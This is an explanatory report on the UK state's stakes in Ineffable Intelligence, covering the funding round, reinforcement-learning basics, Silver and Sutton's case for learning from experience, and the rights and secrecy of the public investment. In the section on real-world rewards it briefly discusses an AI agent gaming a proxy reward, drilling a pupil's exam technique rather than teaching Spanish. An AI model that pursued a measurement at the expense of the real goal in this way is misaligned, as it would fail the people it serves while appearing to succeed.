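# The UK government's investment in Ineffable Intelligence through Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank

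## What was announced in April 2026, and who was involved

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company aiming to build artificial intelligence that learns from its own experience rather than from human writing. Its leader is David Silver, a computer scientist who worked at Google DeepMind almost from its beginnings in 2010. On 27 April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from investors, which UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* converts to about £814 million.

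Two of those investors belong to the British state. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank for smaller businesses, invested $20 million (£14.8 million). The Sovereign AI fund, the investing arm of a £500 million government programme to back AI companies, also invested, but the government did not disclose how much. Ministers presented the deal as a way to help an ambitious AI company grow in Britain.

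### The round and its investors

Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the $1.1 billion round. The deal valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion and was Europe's largest seed financing to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. Seven weeks earlier, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had raised slightly less, $1.03 billion, for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company then less than three months old, as Bloomberg reported in *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

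The fullest list of the other investors is in Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). They were:

- Nvidia, the chip designer, and Google
- the investment firms DST Global, Index Ventures, EQT Ventures, Evantic Capital, BOND Capital and Flying Fish Ventures
- the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research
- the British Business Bank and the Sovereign AI fund
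- a number of "angels", individuals who invest their own money.

The Bank's press release does not list Wellcome among the investors, but *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, EQT Ventures' account of its own investment, does. Google is also an investor, so Silver's former employer now owns part of his new company.

Of these investors, the Bank was unusual in publishing how much it invested. Sequoia, Index and EQT gave no figures in their own announcements. In Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin called the investment "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* describes it as in some ways "the ultimate people bet", meaning a bet on Silver. Investors had little else to judge, because the company was five months old and had nothing to sell.

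### What the financial terms mean

A hypothetical company has 80 shares, all owned by its founder. To raise money, the founder creates 20 new shares and sells them to outsiders at £10,000 each. This is the company's seed round, its first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and it raises £200,000. The company now has 100 shares, so each one represents 1% of its equity, or ownership.

At £10,000 a share, the company's 100 shares are worth £1 million. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation excludes the £200,000 of seed money, so it is £800,000. An investor's percentage is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation. If one investor supplies £150,000 of the seed money and another supplies £50,000, they are co-investing and receive 15% and 5% of the company.

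Dilution happens later, when the company issues more shares to somebody else. Suppose it sells another 100. The investor still has five shares, but now out of 200, so the stake has dropped from 5% to 2.5%. This need not be a loss. If the new investors paid £30,000 a share, the five shares are worth £150,000 on paper, three times what they cost. *Raising equity funding*, a guide for business owners from the public agency Scottish Enterprise, also says that the smaller holding should be worth more than the larger one was. But an investor who wants to keep the same percentage has to buy more shares in each new round.

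Venture capital is money that specialist funds put into young companies that could grow very fast, typically before they make a profit or even a sale. Most of these companies disappoint, and the funds plan for that. A fund that puts £1 million into each of ten companies can lose nine of its stakes and still double its money if the tenth stake grows twentyfold. These funds usually work in cycles of five to seven years, according to the British Business Bank's *Which type of equity finance is right for my business?*

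Cooley gave Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation as post-money, so the company was valued at $4 billion before the new investment. If all $1.1 billion went on new shares, the investors in the round together hold about 22%. Many press reports did not specify whether the $5.1 billion was pre-money or post-money. If it were pre-money, the same investors would hold under 18%. Bloomberg's $3.5 billion figure for LeCun's company excludes the money raised. Including that money brings the figure to about $4.5 billion, which is much closer to Ineffable's valuation than the headlines suggested.

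Ineffable's round was a seed round only in the sense that it was the company's first. The term normally suggests a modest sum, and the British Business Bank's guidance for small firms puts a typical angel investment at between £5,000 and £500,000.

### How the company began

Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees. He played a leading part in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in AlphaZero, which played Go, chess and shogi at superhuman level. He later worked with the team behind AlphaProof, a system that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of this work relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and Ineffable intends to take that method much further. Silver is also a professor at University College London, a post he kept when he left DeepMind.

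Fortune reported Silver's departure on 30 January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). He had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally returned. The new company had already been registered on 19 November 2025, and Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, according to CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial copy of the public register.

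George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor, set up the company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, found his name in filings at Companies House, the official register. A month after Silver joined the board, Rose ceased to be a "person with significant control", the register's term for anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes or controls it in some other way. Rose left the board in July. His own web page lists him as a "founding advisor". A company spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get the business running, and that Silver does not regard him as a cofounder.

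Rose was still one of the directors when the government announced its investment in April 2026, though the official statements mention only Silver. The filings contain no sign of a dispute and are consistent with the company's account that a friend with start-up experience handled the paperwork while Silver was leaving his old job.

Ineffable has since used the word "cofounder" more loosely, giving the title to six new recruits in September 2026. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh came from Google DeepMind, and Alexandre Laterre had run research at InstaDeep, another London AI company. The sixth, Heather Gorham, had been a partner at Flying Fish, the Seattle firm that was Ineffable's first investor, according to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin noted that the company was then ten months old and had no product.

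Silver has promised to give away everything he earns from his shares. He made the commitment through Founders Pledge, a charity that collects such pledges from entrepreneurs. Tech.eu reported that it was the largest pledge in the charity's history and could come to several billion if the company succeeds.

### The public bodies

In April 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI policy, and its press office handled the announcement. Liz Kendall was its Secretary of State, and Kanishka Narayan was the minister for AI. Rishi Sunak had created the department in 2023, when he was prime minister, to help secure Britain's place as a science and technology "superpower" by 2030, and it later took on digital government. Andy Burnham dissolved it soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. Dunlop criticised the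 decision in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

Sovereign AI, part of the government's AI effort, was only weeks old at the time of the deal. The name refers to both a government unit and the fund through which it invests. In its press release of 27 April, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the UK government likened Sovereign AI to "a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it". It said Sovereign AI typically invests £1 million to £10 million, though each company's circumstances differ. It declined to disclose the amount invested in Ineffable, saying such figures are commercially sensitive, but said it was in addition to the Bank's money.

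Besides cash, Sovereign AI offers start-ups faster visas for foreign specialists, access to national datasets, and up to a million GPU hours each on Britain's public supercomputers, according to its website. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI systems. In its notice of the deal, Sovereign AI (2026) listed Ineffable among the companies receiving help with computing and visas, but did not say how much of either.

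Ineffable was the second company in which the fund bought shares, after Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure. Six other companies had received supercomputer time, and in several of those cases the fund also obtained a right of first refusal on future investments, meaning that the company must offer it the chance to invest before turning to others. Officials counted all of these companies when they said that the unit had backed eight.

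The British Business Bank is older and far larger than Sovereign AI. The government set it up in November 2014 and owns all of it. It helps smaller businesses get finance, but has no branches and takes no deposits as an everyday bank would. By March 2025, its core programmes were supporting £23 billion of finance for almost 64,000 businesses. It made the Ineffable investment through British Patient Capital, a commercial subsidiary that invests on its own behalf and manages money for outside investors. The British Business Bank counted nine AI investments in the preceding twelve months, including the self-driving company Wayve and the voice-assistant company PolyAI.

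The fund and the Bank were partners in the deal but invested separately. They shared a law firm, Ashurst, which described the Bank as a longstanding client. In November 2026 both invested again, this time in the chip designer Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

### What officials said the investment was for

The government's release describes Ineffable as "anchored in Britain", and the fund's notice describes it as "built and anchored in the UK". Kendall said the deal would help ensure that the country "isn’t just an AI taker but an AI maker". Josephine Kant, head of ventures at Sovereign AI, said founders should "never have to choose" between their ambition and their home. George Mills, investment director at the Bank, said it was glad to back strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK".

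"Anchored in Britain" presents the company's location as settled, while Mills's "stay" implies that it could change and that public money might influence it. None of the officials said whether they meant the staff, the research, control of the company or its eventual profits. They were clearly confident in Silver. Charlotte Lawrence, who runs the Bank's direct investments, called him "a generational talent", although according to the notes at the end of the same release, the transaction implies no endorsement of Ineffable by the Bank or the government.

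The announcement did not disclose how much the fund invested, so a reader could not tell how much of Ineffable the public owns, or whether the shares give the state any say in what the company does. Private investors appear to have supplied nearly all of the record sum, and the founder already lived and taught in London, so it is fair to ask what difference the public money made. Ineffable's stated goal is to build superintelligence, AI that would surpass human beings, and the government now both owns shares in the company and runs the AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

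## What an AI that learns for itself is, and what Ineffable plans to build

Ineffable plans to build a self-taught system that it calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin describe a system that would start with basic motor skills and go on to work out language, science and mathematics for itself. The method, reinforcement learning, is decades old, and a very small example is easy to work through by hand.

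### How reinforcement learning works

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it deals with, such as a chessboard, a video game or a laboratory. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

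Rewards often come late. A chess player may make forty moves before winning, so the agent needs some way to judge a position by what is likely to follow. Researchers use the discounted return, which adds up all the later rewards but counts distant ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as 0.81 a step after that. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's estimate of the return it will get from there.

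After every step, the agent corrects its estimate with this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The error, in square brackets, is what the step now appears to be worth minus the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error to correct at once.

Suppose a path has two squares, A and B, followed by a goal. Moving from A to B gives no reward, and moving from B to the goal gives a reward of 1. The values of A and B start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The walk ends at the goal, so the goal's value stays at 0.

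On the first pass, the agent moves from A to B and receives no reward. B's value is still 0, so A's value stays at 0. The agent then moves from B to the goal. The error for B is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and B rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second pass, the error for A is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and A rises by half of that, to 0.225. The move to the goal then raises B to 0.75. On the third pass, the error for A is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, so A rises by another 0.225.

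| After pass | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more passes, the estimates approach the true returns, which are 1 for B and 0.9 for A. A never earns a reward directly, so its estimate comes from the estimate for B. Basing one estimate on another is called bootstrapping, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes as central to the field.

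The agent has no choices on this path. If A also had a door to a dead end worth 0, the agent could compare the two values and go to B, and that comparison would be a policy. It would first have to try the door to learn where it led, which is why agents need to explore. Real problems have too many states to list in a table, so modern systems use a neural network to estimate the values.

The agent learned that B was a good place to be without being told, but somebody built the path and decided that the goal was worth 1.

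### How this differs from training on human text

The large language models behind today's chatbots are first pre-trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The correct prediction is whatever a person wrote. During this stage, the models take no actions, and their predictions don't affect any environment.

The leading laboratories then add reinforcement learning. Sometimes the reward reflects which of the model's answers people prefer. For programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the result instead, by running the code or comparing the final answer with a known one. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a 2025 paper in Nature, reinforcement learning is a key part of improving language models beyond what their pre-training data demonstrate.

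The most capable current systems are built with both methods. Ineffable intends to use no human text. Huang and Lin describe a "clean base", with no pre-training and no human data.

Pre-training runs a fixed collection of data through the computers, whereas a reinforcement learning system has to produce its data as it repeatedly acts, observes the result, scores it and updates itself. NVIDIA, which is working with Ineffable on the engineering, expects this to put different demands on memory and on the connections between chips.

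### The record from Go to mathematics

AlphaGo learned first from games that people had played and then improved by playing against itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of Go but no human games. Huang and Lin credit removing human data with raising the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points higher than an opponent should win more than 99.9% of the time.

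That comparison overstates the benefit of dropping human data, because DeepMind had also improved the design in other ways. DeepMind's 2017 figures include an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, which started from human games but used much of the newer design and had already reached a rating of about 4,860. Most of the gain therefore came before DeepMind dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero still beat Master easily, and AlphaZero later learned chess and shogi from their rules alone, so human examples were at least unnecessary in these games.

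Mathematics has no opponent to beat and no final score, so AlphaProof uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. The agent's actions are steps in a proof, and it succeeds when Lean accepts the finished proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the method.

AlphaProof did use human data. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. To give it problems to practise on, a system built on Gemini, Google's language model, turned about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper.

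At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that together they reached the standard of a silver medallist. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. The researchers reported limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

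AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to find proofs that nobody had shown it, which is good evidence that an AI can learn by experience. But human proofs, human problems and a language model trained on human text all helped, so AlphaProof is weak evidence that an AI can learn without people.

### A learning rule found by machine

People invented the update rule for A and B. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine could find a better one. Silver was the last of the paper's nine authors. The first, Junhyuk Oh, now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, as Kahn reported, so the paper is probably the best public guide to the company's approach.

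In the experiment, many agents played video games. A second neural network took in each agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produced the targets that agent should adjust towards. The researchers then altered this second network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward. After many rounds, the second network had become a learning rule.

Each agent produced a policy and some predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified. The second network had to learn how to use these predictions. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions came to contain information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards or moments when the agent's choice of action would be uncertain.

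The first rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, better than earlier rules designed by people, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blog summary. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Disco57 also worked in games that the researchers had not used to develop it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A later rule, Disco103, drew on a wider range of environments and did better still.

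The results on unfamiliar games matter more than the Atari score, since the researchers had developed Disco57 on those Atari games. These results suggest that a general learning method can be developed from experience, and that more varied experience improves it. But all these environments already had a score.

### The case for learning from experience

A year before the investment, Silver made the wider argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had once taught him. They argued that most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be. An agent that learns from experience produces its own data, and the data improve as the agent does. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as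 it did.

Silver and Sutton also argued that human judgement limits what an agent can learn. If an expert scores an agent's ideas before anyone has tried them, the agent will learn to avoid good ideas that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what actually happens. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted, rather than from an expert who marks the recipe without baking it.

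They give the example of a machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical event by spirits, while one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To get beyond these explanations, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and change their minds. An AI trained only to imitate people could learn their mistakes along with their knowledge.

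This is a strong argument against relying on human data alone, but a weaker one for using none. A machine that knew Newton's mechanics and could run experiments might well reach relativity sooner than one that had to rediscover those mechanics first. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, and suggest that a little human data could support a great deal of independent learning. Ineffable's plan, as its investors describe it, goes further than the essay.

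*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, accepts much of the essay but objects that people also learn from one another through language. This is also a practical problem, because a superlearner that invented its own mathematics and language would still have to explain its discoveries to people before anyone could use them.

### Do other AI systems only repeat human patterns?

The UK government said that Ineffable's AI would discover new knowledge, "not just repeat patterns from human data". This is roughly right about the difference between two ways of training, but misleading about what other companies' AI can do. During 2026, language models produced new mathematics, including answers to long-standing open problems. Developers train such models first on human text and then with reinforcement learning.

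The laboratories do not publish full details of how they train their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success comes from each stage. Silver could reasonably credit reinforcement learning with some of it. But starting from human data clearly does not prevent a system from making discoveries, and it may help, because training on the existing literature gives a model information about available methods and open questions.

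Silver makes a similar distinction to the government's. In NVIDIA's announcement, he called building systems that know what humans know the "easier problem of AI", which researchers have "largely solved", and building systems that discover new knowledge the "harder problem". The mixed approach has already made progress on the harder problem. It is still unclear whether a system with no human starting point could go further, or do so at a reasonable cost.

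The government's wording is also looser than the investors'. Its release says that these systems learn by interacting with their environment instead of training "only" on existing data, which would allow for some human data, while Huang and Lin's description allows for none. Silver and Sutton warn against separating experience from human data too sharply. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience.

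### Rewards and environments in the real world

In Go and in Lean, a computer can score an attempt quickly and correctly. Most useful discoveries can't be checked this way. A chemist with an idea for a better battery material, for example, has to make the material and test it. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs. At one test a day, a single laboratory would need about 270,000 years to run that many tests.

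Simulation is one way round this, and Ineffable seems likely to start there. NVIDIA's announcement refers to future models that learn "through simulation and experience". Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* mentions interaction with "engineering environments", and Huang and Lin write of a world built to teach the agent. None describes what these worlds will contain.

People write simulators using the physics they already know, so a system trained in one would still depend on human knowledge, even if it learned from no human text. If the simulator gets the strength of a new alloy wrong, the agent may earn a high reward for an alloy that breaks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents trained in simulators did not progress from closed problems, with exact rewards, to the open-ended problems of the real world.

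Sutton has since co-founded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two defend what they call the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its model of the world. If they are right, a superlearner could not finish learning in a simulator, however good.

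Silver and Sutton argue that the world already offers many measurements that can serve as rewards, such as costs, exam results, heart rates, energy use and the strength of materials. A neural network could combine these into a single reward that suits the user's goal. For someone learning Spanish, the reward might come from exam results. If the user was unhappy with the teaching, that feedback would change how the network calculated the reward. The agent would learn mostly from the measurements, with occasional human feedback to keep the reward in line with the user's goal.

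This proposal is sensible, but a measurement is rarely the same as the goal. An agent rewarded for a pupil's Spanish exam results could drill the pupil in exam technique, and the pupil might not notice until they tried to speak Spanish in Spain. The proposal also reintroduces human judgement, because the user judges the results. This is an improvement on judging untested ideas, but some results are hard for a user to judge. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error, but don't guarantee that this will always work.

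To address the cost of real experiments, they also propose that the agent learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to test plans before acting. Real experience would then correct the model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* provides some evidence that this can work. It introduced Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. But Minecraft is a game, and the paper notes that moving reinforcement learning from video games to robots usually takes a lot of expertise and computing.

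Some delays would remain even with a very good world model. Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug would still have to go through trials, and suggest that such waits could act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement. These waits would also slow the medical breakthroughs the government hopes Ineffable will bring.

### What Ineffable has shown so far

Ineffable has not yet published any evidence that its approach works. By August 2026 it had released no paper, demonstration, benchmark result or timetable, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, and no technical result had come to light by December. Its announcements have been about money, staff and computing, including a June deal with Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). NVIDIA's announcement says the work may need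 new kinds of model and new training algorithms, so important parts of the design are probably still undecided.

The forecaster FutureSearch put the median date for Ineffable's first public result at February 2028, with an 80% range from February 2027 to June 2030. It gave a 33% chance that the result would involve games or simulated environments, the most likely subject, followed by mathematics at 18%. It gave a 23% chance of no public result by the end of 2028. These are an outsider's guesses about a secretive company, though long silences are normal in this kind of research.

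A discovery that held up in a real laboratory, made by a system that had never trained on human data, would be much stronger evidence for investors than another win at a game. They would not learn much from a game win, since Silver's teams at DeepMind were already winning at games a decade ago.

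## How large the public stake is, what rights it carries and who decided on it

The public probably owns between 0.4% and 0.7% of Ineffable. The exact figure depends on how much the Sovereign AI fund invested, which the government has kept secret. Even on a generous estimate, the holding is too small to give the state any control through votes. Any real influence would have to come from a contract with the company.

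### Estimating the share

The British Business Bank put $20 million into a company with a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, so its share is:

20 ÷ 5,100 = 0.39%

The same $20 million was 1.8% of the $1.1 billion that Ineffable raised. The $5.1 billion is Cooley's post-money figure.

The only figure available for Sovereign AI's investment is the UK government's typical range of £1 million to £10 million. An investment in that range would be worth $1.35 million to $13.5 million at the exchange rate UKTN used for the Bank's money, or 0.03% to 0.26% of Ineffable. With the Bank's share, the total public stake would be 0.42% to 0.66%.

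Ineffable was not a typical company, however, and published figures for the fund's investment limits vary. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) gave a range of £5 million to £10 million. Sovereign AI's strategy essay, *From investment to sovereignty*, applies the £10 million limit to early-stage investments. The fund's home page, *Backing British AI Startups*, shows £1 million to £10 million, but its description for search engines gives £1 million to £20 million. Boardwave (2026), a network for software company leaders, also described a £20 million cap.

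Ineffable was raising money for the first time, but at a valuation more typical of a much older company, so the fund could have invested more than £10 million. If it invested £20 million, the combined public stake would be 0.92%.

| If the fund invested | Public share | Share if $5.1 billion were pre-money | Share after one later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.42% | 0.34% | 0.33% |
| £10 million | 0.66% | 0.54% | 0.53% |
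| £20 million | 0.92% | 0.76% | 0.74% |

The last column starts from the post-money figure. It assumes that Ineffable later raises $3 billion at a post-money valuation of $15 billion, and that neither public investor takes part. The new investors would own 20% of the company, so every existing percentage would fall by a fifth. The Bank's would drop from 0.39% to 0.31%, but its shares would be worth about $47 million on paper. To stay at 0.39%, the Bank would have to spend about $12 million more.

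The public's share of the votes may be slightly higher than its share of the value, because investors usually count options promised to staff as though they were already shares, and options carry no votes. The public stake would be slightly smaller than estimated if some of the $20 million belonged to the outside investors whose money British Patient Capital manages. The British Business Bank did not say whether any of it did.

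### What the company's filings show

By late May 2026, CorpSignals listed notices of new share issues dated 12 March, 7 April and 8 May, the last of them eleven days after the announcement. The seed round may have closed in stages, or the company may have been giving shares to staff. These notices normally give the number of shares and the price paid, but not the buyers' names.

CorpSignals also listed a single owner with at least 75% of the company, a British resident who joined the register in January and is almost certainly Silver. The entry may predate the seed round, but it could still be accurate. The round's investors hold about 22%, so Silver would still have 75% if staff, early backers and any other holders had no more than about 3% between them.

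Ineffable's first confirmation statement would be a better source, because it should show how many shares each public investor holds. A private company files this statement every year to confirm its details and list its shareholders. Ineffable registered on 19 November 2025, so its first statement was due by 2 December 2026.

In September, Kahn still reported a valuation of $5 billion, so there had probably been no new round by then to dilute the April investors.

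### What a small shareholder can do

The Companies Act 2006 gives shareholders additional powers when they hold certain percentages of the votes. The costs below are calculated from the April valuation, assuming one vote per share.

| Share of votes | What the holder can do | Cost of a stake this size |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting | $255 million (£189 million) |
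| More than 25% | Block a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes | Over $1.3 billion (£940 million) |
| More than 50% | Pass an ordinary resolution alone | Over $2.5 billion (£1.9 billion) |

Shareholders use ordinary resolutions for matters such as appointing or removing directors. They need a special resolution to change the articles of association, the company's rulebook.

The state's 0.66% holding is less than a seventh of the 5% it would need to call a shareholder meeting. Buying 5% would have cost more than a third of the fund's £500 million, and buying enough to block a special resolution would have cost nearly twice the whole fund.

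The private investors also hold too little to block a special resolution, even if they all vote together. If Silver still has 75%, he can pass any resolution without them. These investors put in more than a billion dollars, so they very probably asked for protection that doesn't depend on votes.

Anyone who owns even a single share can see the annual accounts, and can go to court if the company is run in a way that unfairly harms some of its owners. Existing shareholders also have a legal right to be offered new shares before outsiders, in proportion to their holdings, but private companies can remove that right and often do.

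Companies can also create classes of share with extra votes or no votes. The public articles of association would show any such classes, but investors usually put some of their rights in a separate, private shareholders' agreement.

### Rights that investors get by contract

Investors in a seed round negotiate these rights before they invest. The most visible is a board seat, which a lead investor often asks for. Directors make the large decisions, including whom to hire as chief executive and when to raise more money. Some investors instead get an observer, who attends board meetings but can't vote.

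A board seat would give the state only limited control, because directors must by law act in the company's interests, even if a particular shareholder appointed them. A director chosen by the government could argue for keeping a laboratory in London, but could not properly vote for it just because a minister wanted it.

Smaller investors more often get information rights, which entitle them to regular accounts, budgets and news of important events. They may also get a contractual right to invest in later rounds, so they can maintain their percentage stake if they can afford to. Larger investors often have consent rights, which let them veto decisions such as selling the company or creating a new class of shares that ranks ahead of theirs.

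Venture investors also commonly receive a liquidation preference, which lets them recover their money in a sale before ordinary shareholders get anything. If another firm bought Ineffable for $2 billion, the Bank's 0.39% would bring in about $8 million, but with a standard preference it could take back its original $20 million instead. At any price above $5.1 billion, the Bank would get more by taking its percentage.

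Nobody has said which of these rights the public investors have, including the Bank, the fund and both sides' lawyers when they announced the deal. CorpSignals listed two directors in late May, both of whom had joined before the deal, so no investor had taken a board seat in the first month after it. A board observer would not appear on the register. By normal practice, an investor with well under 1% might expect information rights and perhaps a right to join later rounds, but not a veto.

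The UK government did not mention a right of first refusal over Ineffable. The fund got such a right from several companies that received supercomputer time. Those companies had not sold the fund any shares, so the right gave it a way to share in their success later. A right to join Ineffable's later funding rounds would serve much the same purpose. Without one, the company could exclude the state from any round in which better-known investors wanted all the shares.

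### Who made the decision

The fund buys shares through British Technology Investments (BTI), an existing government-owned company. According to the UK government's *British Technology Investments Ltd*, BTI also invests in advanced technology firms through a separate programme, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, described the approval process in two written answers to Parliament on 22 May 2026. In the answer on governance, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), he said an independent investment committee would take "the vast majority" of decisions, with authority from BTI's board. The board could decide exceptional cases itself and would review the fund's performance. A separate Sovereign AI Strategy Board would oversee the whole programme.

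Narayan said in his answer on appointments, also on Parallel Parliament, that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and how much risk it can take, and are accountable to Parliament for it. The fund's managing partner chairs the investment committee, which can approve investments up to a set limit. The committee reports every month to BTI's board and also reports to the strategy board.

The managing partner is a civil servant and ministers don't pick the companies, so the committee Narayan called "independent" has some distance from politics. But it is not independent of the fund, because its chair also leads the search for investments. Private venture firms work similarly, with partners voting on deals that they or their colleagues have found. The fund's main check on this arrangement is BTI's board.

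It is not clear how much of this applied to Ineffable. Narayan was writing 25 days after the government announced the investment, and he described what the bodies "will" do. The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, joined in May, so somebody else must have chaired any committee that approved the deal. Narayan did not state the committee's limit, so Ineffable may have been an exceptional case for BTI's board.

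The role of James Wise, the fund's chair, is also unclear. In mid-April, Tech.eu described Wise as heading Sovereign AI with Josephine Kant. The MP who asked about governance wanted to know what part ministers, the department and the chair would play in approving individual investments, but Narayan did not mention the chair in his reply.

Even less is public about the Bank's decision. Its announcement quotes Lawrence and Mills but does not identify who approved the $20 million. The Bank and the fund shared a law firm, Ashurst, which would make sense if they were buying the same kind of share on the same terms.

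Burnham dissolved the department in charge of BTI and the fund, which changed the line of responsibility. By November the Cabinet Office was announcing the fund's investments.

### Market terms and subsidy law

The fund advertises "Market terms. Market speed." on its website and promises to match the terms of any serious venture capital firm. That means paying the same price and accepting the same rights as a private investor. Boardwave called the taxpayer "effectively the limited partner". A limited partner is an outside investor who supplies a venture fund's money and leaves the decisions to its managers.

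Market terms also matter in law because the Subsidy Control Act 2022 sets rules for public bodies that give a business an advantage. They must consider, for example, whether the subsidy is proportionate and whether the business would have done the same thing without it. Competitors can challenge a subsidy before a tribunal.

The Act does not treat support as a subsidy if the business could reasonably have expected the same terms on the market. Lawyers call this the commercial market operator principle. If the state pays £10 million for shares that a private investor would buy for £6 million, the company receives a £4 million advantage. At a price of £6 million, there is no advantage and therefore no subsidy.

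The most convincing evidence of market terms is usually a private investor who puts in a significant amount at the same time and price and with the same rights. Ineffable's round appears to fit this well, since private investors supplied more than 95% of the money even if the fund invested £20 million. Neither public investor has published its price per share or its rights, so outsiders can't check that the terms were the same.

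The public investors could meet this legal test and still overpay. Private investors agreed that a company with no product was worth $4 billion before the new investment. If that was too high, the public investors overpaid at the same rate. Investing on market terms also leaves the state with little bargaining power, because a founder with plenty of private offers can refuse extra conditions, such as a promise to stay in Britain.

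Sovereign AI also helps some companies, including Ineffable, with supercomputer time. This help is harder to describe as commercial, because the fund's website advertises it as "fully funded" and a private supplier would charge for it. At an illustrative £2 an hour, the maximum of a million GPU hours would be worth £2 million, more than the fund's smallest share purchases. Free computing may well count as a subsidy, although a public body can lawfully give one if it follows the rules.

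Public bodies generally have to enter subsidies of more than £100,000 in a public database, but an investment on market terms is not a subsidy. The fund's claim to be an ordinary investor therefore removes one way the public might have learned how much it invested.

### Why the amount is secret

The government refused to publish the figure, pointing out that most venture capital funds don't publish theirs either. This is a reasonable general policy, because founders who knew what the fund had paid for similar companies could use those figures to bargain for more. A small investment might also look like a lack of confidence in the company.

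The argument is weak in Ineffable's case. Cooley had already published the valuation, which is normally the most sensitive number. The British Business Bank, also owned by the government, announced its $20 million investment on the same day with no apparent harm. Competitors would have learned very little from the fund's figure, and taxpayers could have used it to work out how much of the company they owned.

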